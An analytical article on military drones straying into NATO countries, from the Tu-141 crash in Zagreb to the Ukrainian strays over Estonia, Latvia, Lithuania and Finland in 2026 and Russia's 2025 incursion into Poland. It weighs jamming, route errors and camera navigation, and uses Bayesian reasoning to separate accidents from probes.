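Battle damage is probably the hardest cause to confirm, because an armed drone tends to destroy the evidence when it crashes. Estonian prosecutors closed the Auvere case in October 2026. According to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026), the collision and explosion had damaged the drone so badly that prosecutors could not reliably establish even its origin. Any earlier damage from a fragment would also have been impossible to identify in the wreckage.

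### Doubtful borders

Occasionally the machine is where its operators meant it to be, but the border itself is in doubt. Estonia and Russia signed a border treaty in 2014 that had not come into force a decade later. Older maps cause a smaller problem. Soviet military maps use a different reference grid from GPS, so a planner who copies coordinates from one to the other without converting them can be off by about a hundred metres.

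A drone can cross a border by mistake because its digital map is wrong. In 2010, a Nicaraguan commander whose troops were on land claimed by Costa Rica cited Google Maps, which misplaced the border by more than 2 kilometres in places. A drone programmed to stay within that line could still have crossed the actual border. Such errors matter for patrols close to a border, but they are far too small to explain a drone that comes down deep inside another country.

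### The Tu-141 that fell on Zagreb

Late on 10 March 2022, two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Tupolev Tu-141 crashed about 50 metres from a student residence in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. The Tu-141 is a Soviet reconnaissance jet drone that weighs nearly six tonnes, flies a stored route and lands by parachute. This one had spent about 3 minutes in Romanian airspace, about 40 in Hungarian and 7 in Croatian. It damaged dozens of parked cars but injured no one.

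Croatian investigators presented their findings on 13 April. N1's *Prosecutor's office* (2022) reports that the drone had been in good condition and its engine was off when it hit the ground. Its automatic landing sequence had started, but the main parachute was not properly connected, so the drone ejected it and kept falling. It was carrying an aerial bomb, which exploded and left a crater 5.5 metres wide.

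The inquiry explained why the drone fell on Zagreb but not how it got there. The flight recorder, which might have held the route, was too badly damaged to read. The county prosecutor, Jurica Ilić, would not say whether Zagreb had been the target, and Telegraf.rs' *Aerial bomb bomb with detonator was on it* quotes him as saying the findings covered only the cause of the crash and the damage. Prime Minister Andrej Plenković had earlier left open whether the incident was an error, sabotage or intentional, according to the Croatian government.

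The launch site is easier to narrow down. The Tu-141 has a published range of 1,000 kilometres, and Jennings (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noted that it could not have reached Zagreb from Russian territory. It could have come from western Ukraine, or possibly from Transnistria, the Russian-backed breakaway region of Moldova. Jennings added that Russia's air force no longer had the type. The wreck had an original red star, and forensic examiners found traces of later yellow and blue paint. Ukraine and Russia both denied that the drone was theirs. In November 2022 Croatia's defence minister said that the NATO states it had overflown had made the operator's identity a state secret. A Ukrainian launch looks most likely, but no government has confirmed one.

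It is reasonable to call the drone a stray, mostly because nobody has suggested a good reason to bomb a student district in Croatia. It is less clear which fault sent it there. Inertial drift is unlikely because the drone crossed three countries in about 50 minutes, too little time for a working unit to accumulate an error of hundreds of kilometres. Croatian journalists noticed that the Zagreb district where it fell is called Jarun and that Ukraine has a village called Yarun, so the crash could have been a planning error. But the similar names may be a coincidence, as the planner would also have had to overlook a route across three NATO members. The chief investigator, Mario Pocinok, said that the landing sequence depended on fuel, preset parameters and distance flown. A drone that missed a turn and flew straight on until it reached one of these limits would have ended its flight in the same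 way.

### What cameras and learned models change

A drone that navigated by camera would not depend on a radio signal that could be jammed or spoofed. Engineers have shown that this works over short distances. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a drone that flew for kilometres without satellite navigation, less than 25 metres above the ground, in a contest run by SPRIN-D, a German federal innovation agency. Its cameras and inertial sensors tracked its motion, and a laser scanner measured the shape of the ground. Software corrected the drift in its estimated position by matching changes in ground height against a stored map. No other team in the contest managed kilometre-scale flights.

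These tests covered far less than 800 kilometres. Terlizzi and Fathian (2026), in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, used a neural network to pick out buildings in a drone's camera images and matched the triangles between neighbouring buildings to a map. They tested this on seven real flights, the longest just over 3 kilometres. When the software searched a circle with a 9-kilometre radius, it placed the drone within 100 metres of its true position on all seven flights. With a 12-kilometre radius, it succeeded on five. The one-degree error in the worked example puts a drone 14 kilometres out, beyond the edge of the larger circle, so a system like this would have to correct the position at intervals along the whole route, and it could do so only where there were buildings in view.

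Old maps are another source of error. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (Gao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) simulated drones that started from an unknown position and had to reach a known goal using only a downward camera and an out-of-date map. The software keeps many candidate positions and gives more weight to those where the map resembles the current picture, using an image-matching model that needed no extra training. The study compared it with drones that learned to navigate by trial and error, and with a conventional method that commits to a single position.

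| Method | Success on maps a few years old | Success on maps from before a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Many candidate positions | 91% | 60% |
| Best trial-and-error model | 76% | 36% |
| Single position | 51% | 8% |

Where buildings had disappeared, software using the single-position method still found a match on the map, but in the wrong place, and steered by it with nothing to contradict it. This failure is worrying for flights near a border, and it is similar to spoofing except that no enemy is involved.

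Gao and colleagues also give a condition for when a picture helps. The expected evidence that it supplies against a wrong position is

D = Δ − δ

where Δ measures how badly the map at the wrong position matches what the camera sees, and δ measures how badly the out-of-date map at the true position does. If the map has changed so much that δ is as large as Δ, pictures do not, on average, help to rule out the wrong position, and no change of route fixes that. Over uniform forest in their simulations, the candidate positions kept gathering in places that looked right and were wrong. These were also kind conditions, because the "camera" images were cut from aerial and satellite photographs, without the tilt and blur of a real flight.

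Tracking motion by camera, without a map, has a similar limit. The error can grow without bound over ground with little texture, repeated patterns or poor light, according to *Not Losing Your Way* (2026), which proposes that drones add visible features to the ground. Open water has few fixed features. Jamming makes camera navigation most attractive on the approaches to Russia's Baltic ports, but camera navigation would also be weakest there, because the approaches include the Gulf of Finland, Lake Peipus and a great deal of forest.

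Software that chooses its own path could cause a new kind of accidental crossing. Gao and colleagues tested drones that left the direct route to look for more distinctive terrain. The detours did not raise the success rate, but under their theory a detour could still help where terrain with few distinctive features lies next to distinctive terrain, such as open water beside a coastline. A drone that got lost over the Gulf of Finland and looked for distinctive terrain might well head for the coast of Estonia or Finland.

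## What happened when Ukrainian drones strayed into the Baltic states and Finland in 2026?

In the last week of March 2026, Ukrainian drones came down in both Estonia and Finland, which lie on opposite sides of the Gulf of Finland. There had been earlier strays. On 25 August 2025, a farmer in Estonia's Tartu County found a crater left by a suspected Ukrainian drone, according to LRT's *Suspected Ukrainian drone wreck found in Estonia* (2025). But crossings became frequent only when Ukraine began attacking Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two major Russian oil ports on the gulf, every few days.

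### Ten days in March

Ukraine attacked Ust-Luga five times between 22 and 31 March. Each attack had at least one known stray within a day of it.

| Attack on Ust-Luga | Known strays |
|---|---|
| 22 March | One crashed in southern Lithuania on 23 March |
| 25 March | One hit the Auvere power station in Estonia and one crashed in south-eastern Latvia |
| 27 March | Drones briefly crossed Estonia's airspace boundary over water |
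| 29 March | Two came down near Kouvola in south-eastern Finland |
| 31 March | Two came down in eastern Estonia |

The Lithuanian drone crashed farther south than the others, near Lake Lavysas in the Varėna district, which borders Belarus. OSW thought it had probably been heading for Primorsk, roughly 700 kilometres to the north. If so, it went astray long before it came near the port, so jamming around the port is unlikely to be the reason.

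The strike two days later on the Auvere power station, about 2 kilometres from the Russian border, did little damage. General Andrus Merilo, commander of the Estonian Defence Forces (EDF), said that several waves of attacks had brought strike drones close to the border, and that Russian air defences and satellite interference had probably pushed a few across. Some had entered Estonian airspace only briefly, over the sea. ERR News' *EDF commander* reports that Merilo saw no increase in the military threat to Estonia.

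In Finland, the air force identified one of the drones as a Ukrainian AN-196, a propeller-driven long-range strike drone. The one that fell north of Kouvola still had its warhead, which authorities destroyed in a controlled explosion. Ukraine apologised within a day or so. It said it had not directed any drones at Finland and blamed Russian interference.

On 31 March several drones entered Estonia. Radar and fighter jets detected them, but nobody shot any down, according to European Pravda's *Pieces of unidentified drone found in Estonia* (2026). An army spokesperson said Ukraine had launched them at military targets in Russia (Reuters, in Daily Maverick, 2026). At the time, Estonia knew of debris from at least one drone. Defence Minister Martin Herem's December list has two drones for that day, one in Lake Peipus and one near the village of Hammaste.

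### Rēzekne and the Latvian defence minister

On 7 May two drones entered Latvia from Russia. One exploded at an oil storage site in the town of Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border, and damaged four empty tanks. Firefighters put out about 30 square metres of smouldering ground. Nobody was hurt, but schools closed, and the authorities sent alerts telling people near the border to stay indoors between 4:09 and 8:51 a.m. French fighters from NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission, in which allies take turns guarding Baltic airspace, took off during the alert but did not fire.

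Latvian officials first said they had not shot the drones down because they could not guarantee the safety of people and buildings on the ground, but Defence Minister Andris Sprūds then said, "Drones must be shot down". Prime Minister Evika Siliņa complained about late phone warnings and said Sprūds had lost her trust and the public's. He resigned on 10 May. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) identifies Colonel Raivis Melnis of the Latvian Army as his replacement.

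The same day, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian. Until then, Latvian officials had not ruled out that Russia had flown captured Ukrainian drones into Latvia as a provocation. So a Latvian minister lost his job over a weapon launched by a friendly government, and the argument in Riga was much more about Latvia's air defences than about Ukraine.

### The shootdown of 19 May and the alerts that followed

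At around noon on 19 May, a drone crossed from Russia into south-eastern Estonia. Romanian F-16s on a routine training flight from their base in Lithuania met it, and one of them shot it down with a single missile at 12:14 p.m., south of the town of Põltsamaa, the Estonian Defence Forces reported. Officials had waited until the drone could fall without endangering people or buildings. It was the first time a NATO aircraft had shot down a drone over Estonia.

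Latvia also issued an alert that day. Trains stopped near the Russian border, shops closed, and ninth-grade exams were interrupted. The German broadcaster DW reported that it was not immediately clear whether the two countries were tracking the same drone.

On 20 May, a drone that had apparently come from Latvia set off Lithuania's first air-raid alarm since the country regained independence in 1990. Vilnius Airport suspended flights, and members of parliament and ministers went to a shelter. The drone then disappeared from radar.

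Other drones arrived without any alarm. Lithuanian radar missed the one that crashed in a field in the Utena district on 17 May, and residents reported it. On 23 May a drone that Latvia's sensors had not detected fell into Lake Drīdzis, in the south-east of the country, and exploded on the water. In Estonia, a man mowing grass at Rõuge on 10 June found a drone carrying about five kilograms of explosive. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone carrying about five kilograms of explosives found in Estonia* (2026) quotes an official of the Estonian security police who thought it had been there since 3 June.

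### August to November

Drones continued to stray into the region through the summer and autumn. On 14 August, Latvian forces reported shooting down a Ukrainian drone near Rugāji, in the Balvi municipality. According to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026), it had come from Belarus rather than Russia, most likely affected by Russian electronic warfare.

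At about 2 a.m. on 1 September, Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border during a large Ukrainian attack. One flew towards Narva, a city on the border. Estonia activated ground-based air defences and warned residents, and Turkish fighters took off from Ämari air base. The Kyiv Independent's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* reports that the drone turned back without crossing, but that another entered the south-east of the country about half an hour later. A satellite receiver that failed and then recovered would explain the first drone's turn, though the turn could also have been part of a stored route.

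The alerts of 10 to 11 November covered all three Baltic states. One alert included Kaunas, Lithuania's second-largest city, with about 300,000 people. Sytas and Golubkova reported no injuries there, while in Russia the Ukrainian attack set fire to the port area at Ust-Luga and injured three people.

The most recent alerts came on 27 November. At 2:30 a.m. Latvia warned residents of the Ludza municipality about a drone that had briefly crossed the border. Latvia launched fighters and an interceptor drone, but the interceptor returned without revealing whose drone had crossed or what had happened to it. At 6:41 a.m. an alert went out across six counties in south-eastern Estonia. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that both alerts came during an exchange of strikes between Russia and Ukraine.

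### Estonia's count

Estonia has published the most useful numbers. Herem said on 2 December that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, mostly for only a few minutes, and that six had fallen on Estonian territory. Over the same period Ukraine had used "thousands" of drones against Russian targets near Estonia, according to Daily Baltic, citing Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR.

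That gives a rough rate, but only after a guess about the denominator, because "thousands" could mean almost anything above 2,000.

| Launches assumed | Entered Estonian airspace (39) | Fell in Estonia (6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.95% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 1.3% | 0.20% |
| 5,000 | 0.78% | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | 0.39% | 0.06% |

If the figure of 3,000 launches is about right, another thousand would bring about 13 more crossings and two more drones on the ground, provided Ukraine keeps attacking the same targets by similar routes. This forecast is little help in predicting any particular night, because the crossings came in bunches. The 39 crossings averaged more than three for each day on which any happened, as one would expect if the same jammers or wind affected a whole wave of drones.

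Herem gave places for only five of the six that fell. An earlier ERR report, which Meduza relayed, supplies a likely sixth.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Auvere | Hit the power station chimney |
| 31 March | Lake Peipus | Fell |
| 31 March | Near Hammaste | Fell |
| 19 May | Near Umbursi and Kamari | Romanian F-16 shot it down |
| Probably 3 June | Rõuge | Fell, and a resident found it on 10 June; not on Herem's list |
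| Unknown | Near Aakre | Authorities found the wreckage on 24 August |

The total of six is correct if the Rõuge drone belongs in it. The Aakre entry is slightly suspicious because the farmer's 2025 find was also in southern Estonia, almost exactly a year earlier, but that is probably a coincidence, since Herem was listing the events of 2026. Reports also differ on the start date. *Естонія нарахувала 39 українських дронів у своєму небі* (Костенко, 2026) dates the whole count from 27 March, which would leave out the Auvere strike of 25 March.

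A bigger problem is that Estonia does not detect every drone. Its radars pick up objects below 100 metres only intermittently, Herem said, and the authorities do not know when the Aakre drone arrived. The figure of 39 is therefore a minimum. It also covers only Estonia, so the share of Ukrainian drones that strayed into any NATO country must be higher, but nobody has published the numbers needed to calculate it.

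### Competing explanations

Route errors, one of the causes Herem listed, probably account for some of the shortest crossings. He has said that some Ukrainian drones clipped the edge of Estonia on their way to targets in Russia, and that on several occasions Estonian forces were prepared to shoot them down. A drone that briefly crosses a border and then continues to its target is navigating well enough, so the most likely explanation is that someone planned its route too close to the border.

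Jamming or spoofing fits the longer strays better. During one overnight alert, the Estonian military detected fewer than ten drones in or near the country. Some flew straight and others flew irregular paths, which military spokesman Arold took as a sign of Russian countermeasures, according to Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach*. The shape of a track is fairly weak evidence, though, because a stored route can include bends, and a drone navigating from a slightly false position may fly quite straight in the wrong direction.

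Kyiv goes further and says that Russia does this on purpose. After the Rēzekne strike, Sybiha said that Russian electronic warfare was "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". *What to make of Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace* (Gayle and Schultz, 2026) reports that after the shootdown of 19 May, Ukraine blamed Russia for taking control of drones and redirecting them towards NATO members. Höller called Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation so far that Moscow uses this tactic. Calling it confirmation seems too generous, because Sybiha was in a position to know who launched the drones but not what the Russian crews intended, and his government had an obvious interest in blaming Russia.

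All but two of the fifteen or so drones known to have come down in the four countries landed in fields, trees and lakes, which looks much more like disruption than aim. The best argument that Russian crews want the drones to land in NATO countries is that the other two hit a power station at Auvere and an oil depot at Rēzekne, since a drone wandering at random there should nearly always end up in forest, farmland or water. But Auvere is close to the approaches to Ust-Luga, and a drone built to find oil tanks with a camera in the last seconds of its flight might pick out the wrong ones after losing its way. Nobody has published evidence that the Rēzekne drone had such a camera.

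### Moscow's charge that the Baltic states opened their airspace

Russia disputes that the drones strayed. On 31 March the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia would respond if other countries let their airspace be used for hostile activity against it. Russian officials suggested that the Baltic states were doing this, and by November the foreign ministry was stating as fact that Estonia was doing so.

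Ukraine probably did not have a deliberate corridor through Baltic airspace, because it would surely have sent more than one or two drones in every hundred through it. Most of the drones that entered also stayed for only minutes, and the best-documented ones came in from Russia or Belarus. A route over Latvia and Estonia would have spared Ukrainian drones hundreds of kilometres of Russian air defences on the way to Ust-Luga, but they would first have had to cross Belarus or Poland, because Ukraine has no border with any Baltic state.

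The governments concerned have repeatedly denied the charge. Their foreign ministers rejected it jointly on 10 April. Gayle and Schultz reported that Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said in May that Ukraine had not asked to use Estonia's airspace and that Estonia had not granted it. According to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, chargés d'affaires from the three embassies in Moscow also rejected the charge together at the Russian foreign ministry. On 21 May, when Estonia delivered a note of protest to Russia's chargé d'affaires, Estonian foreign minister Margus Tsahkna said the Russians knew the claim was false (European Pravda, *Estonia summons Russian diplomat over threats against Baltic states*, 2026).

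Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic drone incidents and Russian narratives* argues that the Baltic states could not make such an arrangement without the consent of all NATO members. This is legally doubtful, since each state controls its own airspace, but the argument is stronger politically, because three small countries that depend on their allies for defence would be taking a huge risk without telling them. The foundation thinks Moscow is mainly addressing Russians, who might otherwise ask why their air defences keep failing.

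Herem responded sarcastically that more Ukrainian drones had entered Estonia from Russia than had gone the other way, and that Russia had let more of these flights through its airspace than Estonia had. He said Estonia had destroyed a drone flying towards Russia while it was still over Estonia, and asked whether Estonia should send its air defence units to help Russia, according to Daily Baltic's *Kuusk says Russia is playing victim with threats against Estonia* (2026). The destroyed drone is good evidence against the charge of collusion. Moscow can use only one detail in his account, that some drones briefly crossed border areas before attacking Russia, but a handful of brief crossings is very different from Estonia opening its airspace for attacks.

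### Why relations with Ukraine held

None of the four governments turned against Ukraine, partly because it admitted responsibility fairly quickly. It apologised to Finland almost at once, admitted within three days that it had launched the Rēzekne drones, and apologised again after the shootdown over Estonia. It also offered to send its own experts to help the affected countries. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet Union took five days to admit that one of its fighters had stopped KAL 007.

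The admissions came with an explanation that the other governments already believed. After the March incidents, OSW observed that the Baltic governments were stressing Russia's responsibility as the aggressor and treating Ukraine's strikes as self-defence. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, said much the same after another round of strays. He approved of the attacks on Russian ports because they cut off Moscow's income, and asked only that the drones and debris stay out of Estonian airspace, according to The Public's *Estonia supported the strikes on Russian ports*. Tsahkna went further in June, calling the stray drones an acceptable burden for Ukraine's allies in return for Russia's defeat, according to Костенко (2026), *В Естонії прокоментували падіння на території НАТО українських дронів*.

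Latvia's conduct in August is perhaps better evidence than any of these statements. Its armed forces shot down a Ukrainian drone but refused to publish the model, to avoid affecting Ukraine's planned operations. A government that suspected Ukraine of carelessness or bad faith would have had little reason to keep the model secret.

Nobody has died in these incidents. Höller, writing after Rēzekne, attributed this mostly to luck, and he has a point. The tanks at Rēzekne were empty, the warhead near Kouvola did not explode, and the Rõuge drone lay for a week where anyone could have walked up to it. Deaths need not end a country's support for Ukraine, since Poland continued its support after a missile killed two people at Przewodów in 2022. But a death would make it much harder to call the drone incursions acceptable.

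### Russian threats

Relations with Russia worsened during the year. On 22 May eight Nordic and Baltic foreign ministers condemned Russian threats to use force against Latvia and other states in the region. Estonia protested again on 8 July over what it described as a continuing disinformation campaign against the Baltic states (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ministry of Foreign Affairs delivers note to the Russian Embassy*, 2026). On 1 September Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova threatened a destructive response to what Moscow regards as anti-Russian steps in the Baltic states, according to Noviny.sk's *Rusko hrozí Pobaltiu „ničivou“ reakciou. V Estónsku zasahovali lietadlá NATO* (2026).

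The sharpest exchange came in late November. On 23 November the Russian foreign ministry summoned Marek Ühtegi, Estonia's chargé d'affaires, accused Estonia of quietly letting Ukraine use its airspace, and described Estonia's conduct as "on the verge of triggering open war". The Straits Times' *Moscow accuses Estonia of hostile actions on ‘verge of triggering open war’* (2026) notes that this followed Estonia's announcement that it would close its land border with Russia, and that the airspace charge was one of several complaints. The dispute was therefore not only about drones.

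A week later, Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko told the state news agency RIA Novosti that Russia would answer Estonia's hostile actions with "military-technical" measures and take them into account in its military planning. The Russian daily Kommersant reported the remark alongside Michal's denial in *МИД РФ пообещал учесть «враждебные действия» Эстонии в военном планировании* (2026). In the original interview, *Россия учтет в военном планировании враждебные действия Эстонии* (2026), Grushko also said that Estonia's behaviour was increasing the risks.

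It is hard to judge how seriously to take this. Kaimo Kuusk, a former Estonian ambassador to Ukraine who is now in party politics, thinks Moscow is lashing out because it cannot tell its own leadership that its air defences are failing. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung does not think the incidents have fundamentally changed how the Baltic states see their security situation. Both may be right about the motive, but the danger is that a public accusation outlasts the reason for making it. In March Peskov was warning about what other countries might do, but since November Russia's official position has been that Estonia is already taking part in attacks on Russia. The next drone that accidentally crosses Estonia and then hits a Russian port will therefore look like confirmation to Moscow.

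### Pressure at home

Domestic politics pushes the Baltic governments towards shooting sooner. Sprūds lost his job partly because nobody fired, and other defence ministers in the region will have noticed. In the following months Latvia shot down a drone over its own territory and sent up an interceptor against another. Firing is also risky because wreckage and missiles that miss fall to the ground, and some of these drones are within minutes of the Russian border.

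The public also expects a warning each time, which the armed forces cannot always give. Estonia issued no alert on three of the 12 days. On 27 March and 18 July the drones only grazed the boundary over water, and Herem said that their flight paths did not justify an alert. In the third case, nobody had tracked the drone that came down at Aakre. Herem said that more radars and acoustic sensors would help a great deal, and that Latvia already had a somewhat better picture of its airspace.

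Sensors alone would not solve the problem. Estonia has weapons that can destroy drones, but keeping those weapons ready around the clock in peacetime would take more than 1,000 people serving all year, Herem said. The country could find those people through partial mobilisation in a military threat, but he did not think it reasonable to call up reservists for this in peacetime.

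## How can a government tell an accident from a deliberate probe?

Ukraine admitted launching many of the drones that strayed into the Baltic states and Finland, so their governments seldom had to guess at intent. Russia has admitted very little about the drones that have entered Poland, Romania and Lithuania. Those governments have to judge from indirect evidence whether a crossing was an accident or a probe, a deliberate crossing to test how quickly a country notices an intruder and how it responds.

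### What the evidence can show

The most direct evidence is the route stored in the drone's memory. If it has a waypoint in the country where the drone crashed, somebody almost certainly meant the drone to go there. If it ends at a Ukrainian arms factory, the drone probably strayed. But investigators need a readable memory chip, and none survived the crashes at Zagreb and Auvere.

Otherwise governments depend on circumstantial evidence, nearly all of which has both an innocent and a sinister reading.

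| Evidence | Fits an accident | Fits a probe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | One or two machines | Many in one night | Jamming can send a whole wave astray |
| Route | Track wanders after passing a jammer | Track leads to a base or skirts radars | A spoofed drone can fly a neat, wrong course |
| Payload | Same mix as the rest of the attack | No warhead, or a camera | Ordinary attacks include unarmed decoys |
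| Timing | During an attack on targets near the border | Just before an exercise or summit | Some political event is nearly always close |
| Wreckage | Stored route ends elsewhere | Stored route ends in the country | Crashes destroy it, and finders may keep it secret |
| Prior warning | Operator warns the neighbour | Operator stays silent | An operator may not know that its drone is lost |
| Conduct afterwards | Operator admits it, shares data, moves its routes | Operator denies it, and crossings continue | Honest militaries keep secrets too |

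Most of this evidence means little without a comparison. A state that is testing radars has no need to arm its drones, but Russia also sends large numbers of unarmed decoys at Ukraine so that air defences waste missiles on them. A batch of unarmed strays is suspicious only if decoys made up a much smaller share of that night's attack than of the strays. Even then, decoys may have strayed more often because they navigate worse than armed drones.

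### Poland, 9 to 10 September 2025

Russian drones crossed into Poland from about 11:30 p.m. on 9 September 2025 until about 6:30 the next morning, while Russia was attacking western Ukraine. Polish and allied aircraft shot down up to four of them, and Poland closed the airspace over four airports, including Warsaw's main one. Nobody was hurt.

The official count kept rising. Poland told the UN Security Council about 19 drones, and a presidential adviser soon put the figure at 21. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) reports that prosecutors eventually counted more than 30, which had fallen in 27 places. The government was still searching when it gave the early figures, and people went on finding wrecks for months.

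The prosecutors also found that Russia had launched the drones, mostly Gerberas (cheap, light decoys), from mobile platforms in its Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions and in occupied territory. Several crossed Belarus. Most carried no explosives. One came down near Elbląg in the north, and another at Mniszków in central Poland, 300 kilometres from the Belarusian border. Poland's first letter to the Security Council had also named Belarus as a launch site, according to Security Council Report's *Emergency Briefing on Drone Incursion into Poland* (2025), but the prosecutors found only that drones had crossed it.

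Moscow did not admit that the drones were Russian, but, as The Insider noted, it did not directly deny it either. Aleksandr Volgarev, Russia's deputy permanent representative, told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that Russia had not planned to hit anything in Poland and that the drones could fly no more than 700 kilometres (Volgarev, 2025). He also said the Russian defence ministry was ready to discuss the matter with Poland's. At the Security Council the next day, Russia's representative said it was "physically impossible" for the drones to have reached Poland.

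The distances contradict Moscow's range argument. The western edge of the Bryansk region is roughly 540 kilometres from the Polish border, so a drone with the 700-kilometre range Moscow admitted could reach eastern Poland with fuel to spare. Mniszków, where one drone fell, is nearly 800 kilometres from there. Either that drone had a longer range than Moscow admitted, or Russia launched it from somewhere closer, such as Belarus, which would further undermine Moscow's account.

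Poland was certain that the crossings were deliberate. Marcin Bosacki, a Polish deputy foreign minister, told the Security Council that one or two could be a malfunction, "but not 19 times", according to the Polish government's *Poland participates in the UN Security Council meeting on Russian violations* (2025). He also cited the flight paths through two countries and the Russian markings on the drone parts. He then presented a damaged house in Wyryki as a target of the drones. Rzeczpospolita later revealed that the house had been hit by a missile that a Dutch F-35 fired at one of the drones. The mistake does not weaken the evidence from the number of crossings, but it shows that a government under attack can misread wreckage on its own soil.

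Not all of Poland's allies were as certain that the incursion was deliberate. The foreign ministers of Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine called it a "deliberate and coordinated strike", the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reports, and Slovenia's delegate told the Security Council that such mistakes do not happen. President Trump speculated on 11 September that it might have been a mistake, according to Brussels Signal's *Drums of war echo in UN Security Council* (2025). The American representative at the Council condemned the violation, whether committed "intentionally or otherwise", according to the United Nations' *Poland Airspace Breach Sparks Security Council Emergency Meeting as Allies Vow Defense*.

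The evidence favours a probe, though less strongly than Bosacki claimed. Russia launched 415 drones at Ukraine over the two days, so 19 crossings would be nearly 5% and 30 would be about 7%. At most about 2% of Ukraine's drones entered Estonian airspace, and earlier Russian attacks had sent only occasional drones into Poland. Some of the wrecks also contained Polish SIM cards, which could have let a drone report its position over the Polish mobile network. However, a Ukrainian website had reported Polish and Lithuanian SIM cards in Russian drones two months earlier, so the cards may have been standard equipment that worked by roaming in Ukraine.

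The best argument for an accident is how widely the drones scattered. They came down in five provinces, from the south-east to within about 80 kilometres of Kaliningrad, and some ran out of fuel. A state testing the defences of a particular base would probably have concentrated them. Belarus, which had warned Poland that drones were approaching, said Ukrainian countermeasures had diverted them. Heavy spoofing could send many drones off course in one night.

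In October 2026 the prosecutors closed the case because they could not identify who had ordered the attack. This does not mean they found it was an accident, since a criminal case needs a suspect. Their conclusion about the motive is in the secret part of the file. Rzeczpospolita reports that investigators lean towards a test of Polish procedures that was also meant to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. If investigators recovered a stored route from any of the wrecks, they have not published it.

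NATO responded before it had established whether the incursion was deliberate. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which a member can do whenever it feels threatened, and the allies met on 10 September. Secretary General Mark Rutte said that a full assessment was still under way and that the incursion was reckless whether or not it was intentional. Two days later NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation that added allied fighters and air defences along its eastern flank. This was a sensible response under uncertainty, because better air defences help against both accidental and deliberate incursions.

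### One drone or twenty

Bosacki's argument about 19 drones can be made more precise with Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a belief when new evidence arrives:

odds of accident after = odds of accident before × P(evidence if accident) ÷ P(evidence if probe)

Suppose a government believes, before it knows any details, that nine out of ten nights with a crossing are accidents, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of an accident. Suppose also that 70% of accidental nights involve a single drone and 2% involve twenty or more. A probing state sends one drone 30% of the time, because a single drone is easier to explain away, and twenty or more 20% of the time. These numbers are made up but not unreasonable.

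| What the government sees | Calculation | Odds of accident | Belief in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | 9 × 0.70 ÷ 0.30 | 21 to 1 | 95% |
| Twenty drones | 9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.20 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |

A single drone crossing the border makes the government slightly more confident that the crossing was an accident. Twenty drones only bring it close to undecided, because it strongly expected an accident to begin with.

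The result depends heavily on the 2% guess. If 5% of accidental nights involved twenty drones, the probability of an accident would be 69%, and if only 0.5% did, it would be 18%. Bosacki's argument in effect treats each stray as independent. If each of 415 drones had an independent 1% chance of straying, about four would be expected to stray, and the chance of twenty or more would be less than one in ten million, which would practically rule out an accident. But drones in the same attack share planners, weather and jammers, so they tend to go astray together, as they did over Estonia. A government with good records could replace the 2% guess by counting how many drones strayed in each earlier mass attack.

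Other evidence changes the odds in the same way. If a mostly unarmed group is twice as likely in a probe as in an accident, the odds of an accident after twenty drones halve to 0.45 to 1, and belief in an accident falls to 31%. But the government should not treat the route, payload and timing as independent when it updates the odds. If a wave of decoys flies one route at one hour, all three may be a single piece of evidence.

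### Russian drones in August and September 2026

The Russian drones that entered Romania in August 2026 came one at a time, and accident is a fairly good explanation. On 16 August a Spanish F-18 shot down a drone that had crossed from Moldova, 24 kilometres north of the city of Galați. It was the fourth shootdown over Romania that year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Suspected Russian drone shot down in NATO airspace in Romania*, and a NATO spokesperson said the drone appeared to be Russian. Four days later another crashed in eastern Romania during a major Russian attack on Ukraine, Euronews' *NATO jets scrambled as drone enters Romanian airspace* (2026) reported. Galați is close to the Ukrainian ports on the Danube, which Russia often attacks, so a drone could end up there by straying only a short distance.

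Russia has also had four years and dozens of incursions to learn that attacks on those ports send drones into Romania. These crossings are foreseeable, like those of Ukraine's stray drones near the Baltic ports, so Romania can hold Russia responsible for recklessness without proving that anyone aimed a drone at Romanian territory.

Lithuania had very little information in the first hours after Italian fighters shot down a drone near Kaunas at about 12:20 a.m. on 15 September. A crisis centre spokesperson said the drone had probably come from Belarus but its origin was still unknown, according to The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026). That caution was reasonable, because NATO jets had already shot down stray Ukrainian drones over Estonia and Latvia that year. The Lithuanian military said it would "not rush to conclusions", according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian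 military withholds conclusions after drone shot down* (2026).

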